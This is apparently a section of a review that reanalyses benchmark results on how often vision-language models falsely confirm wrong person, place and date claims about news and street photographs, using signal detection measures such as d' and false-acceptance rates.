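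(e − p) / (1 − p) ≤ F ≤ e / (1 − p)

For people in the English collection, *p* is 104 out of 2,940, or 0.035. InstructBLIP was right 66% of the time, so *e* is 0.34 and F is between 32% and 35%. The range is narrow because few names were visible, so misses could account for only a few of the errors. The next table applies the same calculation to other English results and assumes that the researchers scored every listed name.

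| Model and type of name | Accuracy | F at least | F at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, persons | 66% | 32% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5, persons | 61% | 37% | 40% |
| Mantis, persons | 63% | 35% | 38% |
| Mantis, persons, with reference photographs | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP, locations | 81% | 15% | 20% |
| InstructBLIP, events | 76% | 12% | 28% |

On that assumption, no model in any English test beat a program that always answers "no", which would score 96% on persons. Mantis with reference photographs would still have confirmed at least one in eight absent persons.

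But the assumption may be false. The paper doesn't specify which pairs of photograph and name were scored, and describes the final data as "around 100 samples per entity type". That doesn't fit a list of 2,940 people, but it fits both the number of articles and the number of visible people, which are each 104. If the researchers scored 100 names, half of them visible, an accuracy of 66% would be consistent with any F from 0 to 68%. If they scored only the visible names, 66% would be the hit rate, and the result would not measure false acceptance.

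The location results give a reason to doubt that the scores included every listed name. DeepSeek-VL lost 17 points on English locations when it received reference photographs. According to the paper, the models made errors because the reference photographs looked different from the news photograph. That difference should make a model reject true names, but only 5% of the listed locations were visible, so rejecting all the visible ones could lower its score by at most five points. Either DeepSeek-VL also accepted many more false locations, which the paper's explanation does not predict, or the scored sample contained a much larger share of true ones.

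InstructBLIP's score on events, however, is consistent with a test that used the full list. The model scored 87% with one of the consistency questions, the same score it would get by answering no to all 501 listed events. The match could be a coincidence, so the figure of 32% for persons holds only if the test included all the listed names.

### Ranking a true set against a false one

The models scored much better on a second test in the same paper. To compare their models with the older system, Tahmasebi and colleagues reused its "document verification" task. A model receives the photograph and two sets of names, the true ones from the article and a tampered set. It gives each name a probability of "yes", and the article counts as correct if the highest probability belongs to a true name.

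InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 scored between 78% and 97% on this task. The older system finds people by matching faces. It collects pictures of the named person, groups the faces in them, and averages the largest group into one reference face, since that group most likely shows the right person. It then compares the reference face with every face in the news photograph. For locations and events, it compares whole pictures, using networks trained to recognise places and types of event.

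| English collection: true names against … | Older system | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random persons | 94% | 86% | 86% |
| Persons of the same country and gender | 93% | 79% | 78% |
| Random locations | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Locations 25 to 200 km away | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| Random events | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| Events of the same class | 75% | 90% | 94% |

Face matching beat both vision-language models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, on persons, and harder decoys lowered its score by only one point. The models' scores fell by seven or eight points, which would be expected if they had partly relied on clues such as gender rather than on the face. On events, the vision-language models beat the older system. Its network recognises a type of event, such as a football match, so it has little information for choosing between two football tournaments. The vision-language models did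 well on such pairs, perhaps because they also recognised things like teams or venues.

Müller-Budack and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in the first version of their system. It scored 76% on outdoor locations when the decoy was 25 to 200 kilometres away, and 69% on indoor ones. For oceans it did no better than chance unless the researchers picked the decoy at random. These figures are favourable because they come from the half of the articles in which the system found the strongest match between photograph and names. The researchers chose that half because most photographs show nothing named in their articles, so there would be nothing to rank.

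LLaVA-1.5 picked the correct set of people in 86% of the English articles with random decoys, but answered only 61% of the separate yes-or-no questions about people correctly. Picking is easier because it only requires the correct answer to have the highest probability of yes, so a general bias towards yes cancels out. A model that gives the right minister a 95% probability of yes and the wrong minister 90% picks the right one, but would still confirm the wrong name if a user asked about that name alone.

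Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the gap. If the ranking task compared one true name with one false one, a score of 86% would correspond to a d' of about 1.5. A model with that d' and no bias towards yes or no would answer about 78% of yes-or-no questions correctly, 17 points more than LLaVA-1.5 did. The ranking task actually compares sets of names, which is usually harder, so the true d' may be higher and the shortfall larger. A poorly placed threshold for answering yes would explain the shortfall. If most of the names were absent, the model must have been biased towards yes, because a bias towards no would have raised its accuracy.

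Ranking sets of names also misses a common form of deception, such as an article with three genuine names and one false one. The tampered set replaces all the persons in an article, or all the locations, and one strong match is enough for a set to rank first. Müller-Budack and colleagues designed the measure this way because a news photograph seldom shows more than a few of the people or places named in the text. As a result, a high score for the article is weak evidence that any one name is correct.

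The older system gives only a similarity score, not a yes or no. In their worked examples, Tahmasebi and colleagues counted any score above 0.65 as a yes. They did not report how many absent people would score above that threshold, so the system's lead in ranking people does not prove that it would make fewer false confirmations.

### Later work with the same collections

All these results come from models that are now two to three years old, and later papers that reuse the collections add little about newer models. *Entity-Aware Cross-Modal Fusion Network for Fine-Grained Entity Consistency Verification* (2026) reports 82% for a network trained for the task, tested with reference photographs on people named in English-language articles. It concludes that the network is far better than existing models, but it compares it only with InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 and leaves out Mantis, which had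 already reached 84% without any training for the task. It also misreads the labels of MMG-Ent, taking the columns for countries and continents to be "comparative consistency" and "consistency with reference images", and such a basic mistake about the test is a good reason not to rely on its results.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ContextGuard-LVLM*, add labels for mood and storyline to the same three collections and report gains over the same two models. They describe their own results as "fabricated yet plausible". The phrase may be left over from a draft, but results described that way can't be used as evidence.

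*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on different pictures: celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, and species of plants and animals. The models are Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, in versions with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The study mainly examines why models get factual questions about a picture wrong, so the researchers first had to check whether a model recognises what the picture shows. They found it too hard to grade answers in which models named the subject in their own words, so they asked yes-or-no questions instead.

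Each picture comes with four yes-or-no questions, one about the true name and three about wrong names drawn at random from the same category. A mammal, for example, is replaced by another mammal. The model passes only if it accepts the true name and rejects the other three. Always answering yes or always answering no fails every time, and random guessing passes one time in 16.

This rule penalises models that lean towards yes much more than models that lean towards no. If errors are independent, Model A from the earlier example, which leans towards yes, would pass 6% of the time, and Model B, which leans towards no, would pass 29%. This is arguably appropriate for fact-checking, since a false confirmation usually does more harm than a missed one.

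Vo and colleagues label every failure "unknown entity", whether the model rejected the true name or accepted a wrong one, so their failure rate cannot be converted into F. Random decoys are also easier to reject than the names a misleading caption would use. The same four questions would suit news photographs well, with decoys from the same country or type of event, and with yes answers to true and false names reported separately.

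## Benchmarks that put a wrong name in the question

Researchers have also tested false names on selected pictures with a clearly visible subject. MME, a 2023 test, includes 170 pictures of actors and 200 of landmarks. Fu and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each picture, one with the true name and one with a false name. They took the pictures from public datasets, so some models may have seen them in training.

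### Actors and landmarks in 2023

MME's two scores, accuracy and accuracy+, are enough to work out how many pictures a model got entirely right, half right or entirely wrong. The share with exactly one right answer is 2 × (accuracy − accuracy+). The table gives the number of pictures in each group for four of the 30 models.

| Model | Actors: both right | One right | Neither right | Landmarks: both right | One right | Neither right |
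|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMM | 147 | 21 | 2 | 163 | 37 | 0 |
| LLaVA | 118 | 48 | 4 | 161 | 38 | 1 |
| InstructBLIP | 58 | 112 | 0 | 40 | 159 | 1 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | 0 | 170 | 118 | 81 | 1 |

When a model gets one of the two questions about a picture right, it has usually said yes to both names or no to both, so the scores give only an upper limit on how many wrong names it accepted. WeMM, the best model on actors, accepted at most 23 of the 170 wrong names (14%). InstructBLIP accepted at most 160 of the 200 wrong landmark names (80%), but its real rate could be far lower, because it may have said no to both names on the 159 pictures where it got one answer right. Fu and colleagues list constant yes answers among the common problems they saw, but they don't publish how often each model said yes.

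Fu and colleagues confirm that GPT-4V scored zero on actors because it refused to answer questions about individuals. It did answer questions about landmarks, but it got every question right for fewer pictures than LLaVA, a much smaller model.

WeMM reached 93% accuracy on actors, which looks good for 2023. But Fu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the wrong names, and a model can reject a name of the wrong gender or age without recognising anyone.

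### Questions that take the wrong name for granted

KnowHal, from August 2026, is larger and covers much newer models. It has 1,800 entities in 50 categories, with one picture each. Li and colleagues searched Google Images using queries written with a language model's help, and people made the final selection. Each entity has four ordinary questions and four misleading ones, about the entity itself, its attributes, its relation to other things in the picture, and facts about it. Three annotators checked the questions and kept only those all three approved.

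In the ordinary entity question, the model has to identify what is in the picture. The misleading version substitutes the name of a related entity that isn't there. In an invented example, the picture shows Tower Bridge and the question is "How many towers does London Bridge have in this picture?" A model passes if it responds that this isn't London Bridge, and fails if it answers "two".

Li and colleagues tested 14 models. The first two columns of figures below show the results for entity questions. The last column is the difference between those two, which is the minimum share of entities that a model identified correctly but got wrong in the misleading question.

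| Model | Ordinary question right | Misleading question right | Right on the first and wrong on the second, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2-Mini | 93.0% | 27.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.6% | 40.1% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.6% | 31.8% | 55.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 81.6% | 24.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.9% | 52.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.2% | 45.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 79.1% | 49.9% | 29.2% |
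| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0% | 22.3% | 47.7% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 67.9% | 24.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 51.3% | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38.1% | 31.7% | 6.4% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 35.7% | 29.4% | 6.3% |

Only Qwen3-VL-32B got more than half of the misleading questions right. Doubao-Seed-2-Mini, from ByteDance, was the best at identifying entities. Yet for about two thirds of them, it gave the right name when asked an open question but then failed to correct a wrong name in a misleading one, so ignorance can't explain those failures.

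Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.6 Sol identified more entities than GPT-5.2 but got fewer misleading questions right, about as many as LLaVA-v1.6 from 2024. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family resist false premises better. In both families they chart, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the largest model got more misleading questions right than the smallest. But InternVL3.5's accuracy across all four types of misleading question fell from 34.6% with 4 billion parameters to 33.3% with 8 billion and 31.2% with 14 billion.

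The automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, adds some uncertainty. It agreed with people on 92 of 100 entity answers, but all 100 came from Doubao-Seed-2-Mini, so the check is weak evidence of how it handled other models' phrasing. Even if all eight disagreements had gone in the same direction, Doubao-Seed-2-Mini's true score would be between about 19% and 35%, far below its 93.0% on ordinary questions.

### A score that favours models with less to lose

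Li and colleagues calculate a hallucination proneness score (HPS), which is the proportion of its accuracy on ordinary questions that a model loses on misleading ones. A lower score is meant to be better, but InternVL3.5-8B has a lower average HPS over all four types of question than Gemini 3 Flash (38.4% against 43.0%) even though it got fewer of the misleading questions right (33.3% against 49.3%). Its HPS is lower because it also got far fewer of the ordinary questions right (54.1% against 86.6%).

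If Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 54.1% while its accuracy on misleading ones stayed at 49.3%, its HPS would improve from 43% to 9%. On entity questions alone, InternVL3.5-8B has the best HPS of all 14 models, 17%, although more than two thirds of its answers to misleading questions were wrong. Accuracy on misleading questions is a better guide to how often a model answers as if a false premise were true.

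### How far this measures false confirmation

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.7% of the misleading entity questions, but that isn't its false-acceptance rate, because a model that answers "two" to the London Bridge question may have ignored the name and counted the towers it could see. The failure still matters, since the user would come away thinking that the bridge was London Bridge, but it is a different error from answering yes to "Is this London Bridge?"

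The direct question is probably easier to get right, because it prompts the model to consider whether the name is wrong. KnowHal can't confirm this, since it doesn't include both kinds of question. Its results on relations suggest that the form of a question matters. Only the relation questions are multiple-choice, and all 14 models scored higher on misleading relation questions than on misleading entity questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 52.2% on relations and 22.3% on entities. But relations may simply be easier to check.

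We can't calculate a hit rate or d' from KnowHal, because its ordinary entity question asks the model to produce a name. A hit rate measures how often a model accepts a true name that it is given.

The choice of entities also limits the comparison. KnowHal covers organisations, art, and science and technology as well as sport and entertainment, and Li and colleagues don't give separate results for people, places and events. They report that models generally rejected premises that clashed strongly with the picture. A caption that names the wrong one of two similar bridges doesn't clash strongly, so the average over all of KnowHal's entities could overstate how well models handle such captions.

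### Naming without a hint

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name what an image shows when the question doesn't suggest a name. Its 3,500 questions include "What is the name of the natural landmark shown in the image?", for a picture of the Cape of Good Hope. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. Like KnowHal, the collection also covers things that aren't named entities, such as a vehicle's roll cage. The researchers work at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

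In the original results from January 2026, no model's average reached 50%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. These averages leave out the questions about people, because several commercial models refused too many of them. Kimi K2.5 did answer the questions about people, and its F-score on them, which combines accuracy with the share of questions attempted, was 50.9%.

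The low scores on WorldVQA are partly a result of how Zhou and colleagues selected the questions. They tried every candidate question on five leading models, discarded those that all five got right, and removed some of the other easy ones. In the final set, 28% of the questions are ones that none of the five could answer. A score of 47% therefore doesn't mean that a model can't name the subject of half of all photographs. Kimi K2.5 identified 87.6% of the entities in KnowHal.

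Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 0.6% of the questions and gave a wrong or insufficiently specific answer to about 52%. GPT-5.1 declined to answer 16.3%.

Zhou and colleagues also asked five models for a best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The average gap was 38 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, the best of the five, 42 for GPT-5.1, 44 for Gemini 3 Pro and 69 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of at least 95% for more than 85% of its answers. If its accuracy was again about 47%, more than a third of all its answers were wrong despite a confidence of at least 95%.

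The models' stated confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. For Kimi K2.5, ten more points of confidence went with about five and a half more points of accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the figure was only two and a half. These results are for naming, and confidence in yes-or-no answers could be a better or worse guide to accuracy.

Scores have since passed 50%. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) published results for a variant called ForceAnswer, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* lists 53.0% for its own Seed2.1 Pro and 44.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 38.5% in Kimi's table and 34.6% in ByteDance's, so a gap of a few points between models from different tables is weak evidence that one is better. The tracking site LLM Reference lists a top score of 58.1% in *WorldVQA* (2026) but does not give the test conditions.

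### Can a model confirm what it can't name?

In theory, a model that is poor at naming can be good at verification, because naming involves many more candidates. A model with a d' of 2 and no bias towards yes or no would answer 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If it instead had to pick the true name from a list that also contained 1,000 wrong ones, by choosing the name with the most evidence, it would succeed only 12% of the time, because at least one wrong name would usually get a high score by chance. With a d' of 3, the figures are 93% and 41%.

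That calculation assumes the wrong name is picked at random. The advantage disappears if the question contains the wrong name the model would have guessed. The model has more evidence for that name than for the true one, so any threshold low enough to accept the true name would also accept the false one. A misleading caption that names a near lookalike is close to this case.

A name in the question can also help by telling the model what to look for. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of a campus with a white domed stadium. One line of reasoning relies on the general impression and concludes that the campus is the University of Northern Iowa, while another identifies the stadium as the Carrier Dome and reaches the correct answer, Syracuse University. The question "Is this Syracuse University?" would give the model a reason to check the dome.

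Min and colleagues also asked four models factual questions, such as when a building was built, that identified the subject only by a picture. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the subject for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

This doesn't show that the models could have verified the name, because they received only true names and no picture to check them against. A false name could just as easily lead them to recall facts about the wrong subject. Li and colleagues saw something similar in KnowHal, where stronger models sometimes applied facts about the real entity to the false one in the question.

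Zhou and colleagues used a model to confirm the names in WorldVQA. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each picture with its question and answer, told it to "reject all speculation", and asked whether the picture was conclusive evidence for the answer. Gemini 3 Pro could name fewer than half of the subjects in the finished test. The paper reports no trial with deliberately wrong answers, which would have shown whether Gemini 3 Pro rejected false names or accepted every name it was given. Zhou and colleagues also had a person answer each question without seeing the official answer, which is a stronger check.

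Being able to name something is also no guarantee of rejecting a wrong name for it, as Doubao-Seed-2-Mini's results show. Comparing models across the two benchmarks leads to the same conclusion. Four models took both tests:

| Model | WorldVQA, naming | KnowHal, naming | KnowHal, misleading entity questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 59.9% | 28.7% |
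| GLM-4.6V | 19.0% | 81.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.7% | 79.9% | 52.9% |

Qwen3-VL-32B named the fewest subjects in WorldVQA but did by far the best on misleading questions. Kimi K2.5 had the highest naming scores in both tests but missed two thirds of the false premises. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a high naming score is not enough reason to trust a model when the caption it is given may be wrong.

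## Testing claims about where a photograph was taken

GeoVerify asks a model outright whether a picture shows the place in the question, which KnowHal never does. It is the claim-checking half of GeoContext, a September 2026 project by Zhang and Wang. They show a model a street photograph and claim that the camera was within 150 metres of a named place. They had in mind a driver who photographs a drop-off as proof of arrival, and 150 metres is roughly the distance at which ride-hailing and delivery platforms count an arrival as complete. They report separate hit rates and false-acceptance rates for five recent models.

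### How the test works

The photographs come from Mapillary, a service where volunteers upload street pictures with the camera's position. The named places come from Wikidata, which lists their coordinates. The right answer therefore depends only on the distance between two known points, and nobody has to judge what the picture shows.

The test uses 100 photographs from 90 sites in 30 cities. True claims name a place less than 150 metres from the camera. False claims name a place in one of five distance bands. The nearest band, 150 to 300 metres away, represents a driver who stopped one street short, and the farthest is 3 to 6 kilometres away.

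The prompt gives the claim as "This photo was taken within 150 metres of", followed by the name of a place, and adds "Look at the image and decide whether the claim is true." The model must return a yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the things in the picture that led to its verdict. It can't decline, because the prompt includes the instruction "Put your uncertainty in 'confidence', not in the verdict." The name comes without a city or a description, as it would in a driver's app. Answering well requires knowing where the place is and what the streets around it look like.

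### False claims by distance

The published percentages are consistent with 108 true claims and about 940 false ones for each of four models. Zhang and Wang tested Claude Opus 5 on only about a third as many claims because it cost about ten times as much per call. They report the overall F for each model but not the F for each band. The band values in the next table are calculated from H and d', so they may be off by about a percentage point.

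| Model | H | F, all bands | 150–300 m | 300–700 m | 0.7–1.5 km | 1.5–3 km | 3–6 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 79% | 45% | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 35% | 21% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 26% | 25% | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 61% | 53% | 44% | 37% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 71% | 65% | 64% | 59% | 49% |
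| All answers pooled | 69.9% | 37.7% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 30% | 25% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted nearly all the true claims, but also about four in five of the false claims that named a place a street away from the correct one. If half of all claims were true and every false one named a place that close, Gemini's yes answers would be right 54% of the time.

The published values of d' and c are:

| Model | d', 150–300 m | 300–700 m | 0.7–1.5 km | 1.5–3 km | 3–6 km | c, nearest band | c, farthest band |
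|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.68 | 1.61 | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.36 | −1.14 | −0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 1.95 | +0.23 | +1.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.13 | +0.39 | +0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.07 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.82 | −0.68 | −0.37 |
| All answers pooled | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 1.20 | −0.36 | +0.08 |

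No model reaches a d' of 1 in the nearest band, where a platform checking arrivals would need it. Gemini comes closest at 0.68. With this many claims, the margin of error is about ±0.4, so a true value of 1 is just possible. Gemini passes 1 when the false place is at least 300 metres away, Claude Opus 5 at 700 metres, and the two Qwen models at 3 kilometres. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't reach 1 at any distance.

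c is higher for the easier decoys, as it was for InternVL2.5-26B on POPE, but this doesn't mean that the models became stricter. Within a band, differences in c between models do reflect differences in leaning.

Before the experiment, Zhang and Wang decided to call the result informative if the pooled d' was below 0.5 in the nearest band and above 1.5 in the farthest. The values were 0.33 and 1.20, so they call the pooled result inconclusive. Claude Opus 5 is the only model that meets both conditions.

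### Accuracy would pick the wrong model

Only about one claim in ten was true, so a program that always answered no would get about 90% right. Claude Opus 5 would score about 83%, Qwen3-VL-8B 77%, Gemini 68%, Qwen3-VL-235B 58% and Claude Haiku 4.5 43%. Gemini ranks behind two models on accuracy because it answers yes more readily than they do, even though its d' is higher than theirs in every band. It returns to first place on balanced accuracy, with 79% compared with 67% for Claude Opus 5.

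The hit rate is misleading in a different way. In the farthest band, Claude Opus 5 separates true claims from false ones better than any model except Gemini, but its strict threshold means that it accepted only 47.2% of the true claims, the second-lowest share. Someone who tested it only on true claims would wrongly conclude that it was bad at recognising places. The 47.2% is probably based on 36 true claims, which gives it a margin of error of about 16 points either way, but Gemini's 93.5% is far outside that range.

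### A picture from another continent

The two control experiments show that the false acceptances did not come from the names alone. When shown the plain grey field, no model accepted any claim. When shown a street photograph from another continent, Claude Opus 5 and both Qwen models accepted none, and Gemini accepted 3.5%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 36 of the 199 claims (18.1%) about photographs from the wrong continent. Its acceptance rate was 0% for the grey field, 49% for places 3 to 6 kilometres away and 71% for places a street away, so it seems to use the picture, but only for a rough impression. Zhang and Wang's conclusion that it largely ignores the image in this task therefore seems too strong.

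The other models show the same pattern, but less strongly. They reject a claim when the street looks foreign to the named place, and often accept it when the street is in the right city. In effect, they check whether the photograph is consistent with the named place, although the prompt asks about a distance of 150 metres.

### Stated confidence

A platform that ignored every yes with a stated confidence below 0.8 would still keep 83.8% of the five models' false acceptances. The median stated confidence was 0.85 for false acceptances and 0.95 for correct ones.

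| Model | Median confidence in false acceptances | Share at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.95 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.95 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.95 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 65.0% |

Ignoring every yes with a confidence below 0.8 would lower Gemini's false-acceptance rate only from 35.1% to 34.3%. It would not change the rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave all 177 of its false acceptances a confidence of at least 0.8.

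For Claude Opus 5, the same filter would cut F from 13.1% to about 1.3%. The filter is useful only if it keeps enough of the model's correct acceptances, but Zhang and Wang report the confidence of correct acceptances only for all models together. A model that is hesitant about everything would also score well in this table. The sample is small, with about 41 false acceptances, four of them confident.

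### Comparing two photographs

Robots face a version of this problem when they have to recognise a place they have visited before. A retrieval program finds the database picture most similar to the robot's current view, and a second step checks whether the two show the same place. In *Breaking Déjà Vu*, Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, for this check. The models received both photographs but no place name. The researchers prompted them to compare permanent structures, ignore traffic and weather, and assume the places were different unless they found strong evidence of a match.

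The best models still accepted 29% of the wrong matches, which were hard to reject because the retrieval program had picked each one for its resemblance to the robot's view. In rejecting the rest, the models lowered the share of views matched to the right place by only about one percentage point. No model balanced the two kinds of error nearly as well in GeoVerify's nearest band, where Claude Opus 5 accepted 35% of the false claims and rejected more than half of the true ones.

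The strict instructions may explain part of the difference, although Waheed and colleagues found that rewording the prompt had little effect on the results. Having a picture of the same view probably matters more, since the web pictures that Tahmasebi and colleagues supplied often showed another part of the city and did not help with locations.

### When the user's hint is true

GeoHint, the other half of GeoContext, uses open naming, but the user first says "I took this photo near X." The hint is true, and X is between 0.5 and 6 kilometres from the site. Zhang and Wang collected 21,933 answers about 109 sites. They counted an answer as a hit if the place it named was within 1 kilometre of the site and more specific than the city.

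The models named X as the place in the photograph in 24.6% of answers. Gemini did this least often (12.2%) and Qwen3-VL-8B most often (42.3%). The distance of X made little difference, with rates of 27.4%, 22.1% and 24.6% in the near, middle and far bands. This is understandable, because a model can't tell from the prompt how far away X is. But the models could have judged from the name whether a place was obscure, and they still repeated obscure places, which hardly anyone would use to describe where they are, about as often as places that everyone uses (22.9% and 24.4%).

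The effect of the hint depended on the photograph. Zhang and Wang call a site legible if the models got at least half of their answers right without a hint, and 44 of the 109 sites were legible. They then divided the error in each answer by the distance to X, so an answer that repeats the hint has a ratio of 1.

| Distance of the hint | Median ratio, illegible sites | Median ratio, legible sites |
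|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Zhang and Wang take the median ratio of 1.00 to mean that the models simply repeat the hint at illegible sites. The models named X, the hinted place, in 29.6% of their answers there. That share is enough to produce a median of 1.00 if the other answers fall about equally above and below it. The sites are also illegible only to the models, and someone who lives there may recognize the street easily.

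A separate calculation supports the weaker claim that the hint shifts answers toward the hinted location, X. Moving X from 0.5 to 6 kilometres away multiplied the typical error by 2.8. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the hint) to 100 (always repeating it), answers scored 57 at illegible sites and 37 at legible ones.

True information can even make a model worse. At legible sites, only Gemini did clearly worse with a nearby hint than with none, by 8.4 points, after a correction for how the sites were classified. Three models had seemed to do worse before the correction, but some sites had counted as legible only because the answers without a hint happened to be good, which made the hint look bad by comparison. Zhang and Wang therefore classified the sites with a random half of those answers and measured against the other half, repeating this 200 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 20 points from a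 nearby hint, though part of that comes from the scoring, because repeating a hint less than a kilometre away counts as a hit.

The models rank differently on GeoHint and GeoVerify, although Zhang and Wang attribute failures on both to an inability to discount what the user says. Qwen3-VL-8B repeated hints more than any other model, but only Claude Opus 5 accepted fewer false claims. Gemini repeated the fewest hints but accepted about twice as many false claims as Qwen3-VL-8B. One possible reason is that GeoHint requires the model to name a place, so a model that can't identify it will repeat the hint, while in GeoVerify it can say no.

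### What a warning achieves

In another version of GeoHint, the prompt warned that the location given by the user "may be inaccurate" and told the model to rely mainly on what it saw. Zhang and Wang compared 8,215 pairs of answers that differed only in the warning. The warning reduced how often the models repeated the hint, from 29.4% to 21.0% of answers at illegible sites and from 18.7% to 12.6% at legible ones.

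The warning raised the hit rate by 3.9 points at legible sites. At illegible sites the change was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. A model that stops relying on the hint needs other evidence of the location. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3-VL-235B each gained more than 6 points at legible sites, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing. The warning also made answers vaguer, and the share that identified a particular building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%.

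Zhang and Wang had three of the models fill in a checklist of visual evidence, such as road markings, vegetation and the script on signs, before answering, but this did not help. The hit rate did not change at illegible sites and rose by a statistically insignificant 1.0 point at legible ones. The models filled in the checklist properly, marking 7% of the entries "not visible".

The categories in GeoVerify's checklist come from *GeoRC*, in which Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) found that many models rival the best human experts at locating photographs but are very bad at explaining what in the image supports the answer. So the evidence a model lists in GeoVerify is a weak reason to believe its verdict.

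### From drop-offs to captions

GeoVerify covers dense, walkable city centres that tourists visit. An early version of Zhang and Wang's program worked through each city's places in order of fame and produced a set full of sights such as the Brandenburg Gate, so the final version excludes the most famous places and picks at random from the rest. Models would probably recognise famous places more often, so their hit rates may be higher for the places that captions tend to name. The prompts are all in English, and Mapillary's coverage is best in Western Europe and North America.

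The models also had to answer yes or no. A chatbot that can say "I can't tell" might confirm fewer false places. But the models all answered no to the grey field, which suggests that they don't say yes merely because they have to answer.

GeoVerify's biggest gap for testing captions is that it has no decoys between 6 kilometres away and another continent, although a false caption usually names another city or country. When a Facebook user passed off a Brazilian flood as Bulacan, the false location was on another continent, and four of the five models were almost never fooled by decoys that far away. But a flood covers or removes many of the shop signs, road markings and number plates found in an ordinary street scene.

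*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) comes closer to the missing cases. It pairs each of a set of pictures that professional fact-checkers had investigated with its true location and two false ones. GPT-4o supplied plausible false locations by listing where the picture was most likely taken. Given only the name of a location, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.8%, averaging the F1 scores for yes and no. GPT-4o mini scored 67.6%, and Llama 3.2 11B, at 40.0%, did worse than random guessing. Gemini did no better with a map (74.4%) or a satellite image (67.5%) of the location instead of its name. The models date from 2024 and there were only 72 test cases, so the figures give at most a rough idea of how newer models would do.

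### Why dates are harder

A caption can also be wrong about when a photograph was taken. Peterka and Bohacek (2025), in *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata for Media Relevance Assessment*, tested models on claims about both place and date, but without showing them any photographs. Their News Media Provenance Dataset is designed for a future in which each news picture carries a tamper-resistant record of where and when it was taken. The model reads an article, the picture's caption and that record, then decides whether the place and the date each fit the story.

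Few news pictures carry such records yet, so four annotators read 200 articles and wrote down the likely place and date of each main image. GPT-4o then generated unrelated places and dates. Combining the true and made-up details gave 637 cases. The correct answer was yes for about half of the questions.

| Model | Place judged correctly | Date judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81% | 57% |
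| Gemma 2 27B | 77% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 42% |
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 64% | 48% |

No model did much better than chance on dates. One article described an attack on a restaurant owner in Albany, New York, on 29 May 2024. ChatGPT-4o accepted Albany as the place because the article named it. It rejected May 2024 as the date because the picture might have been taken before the attack and much of the article was about the owner's recovery in June. Dates are harder to match because the model has to decide what period the story covers, while it can often match a place just by finding the same name twice.

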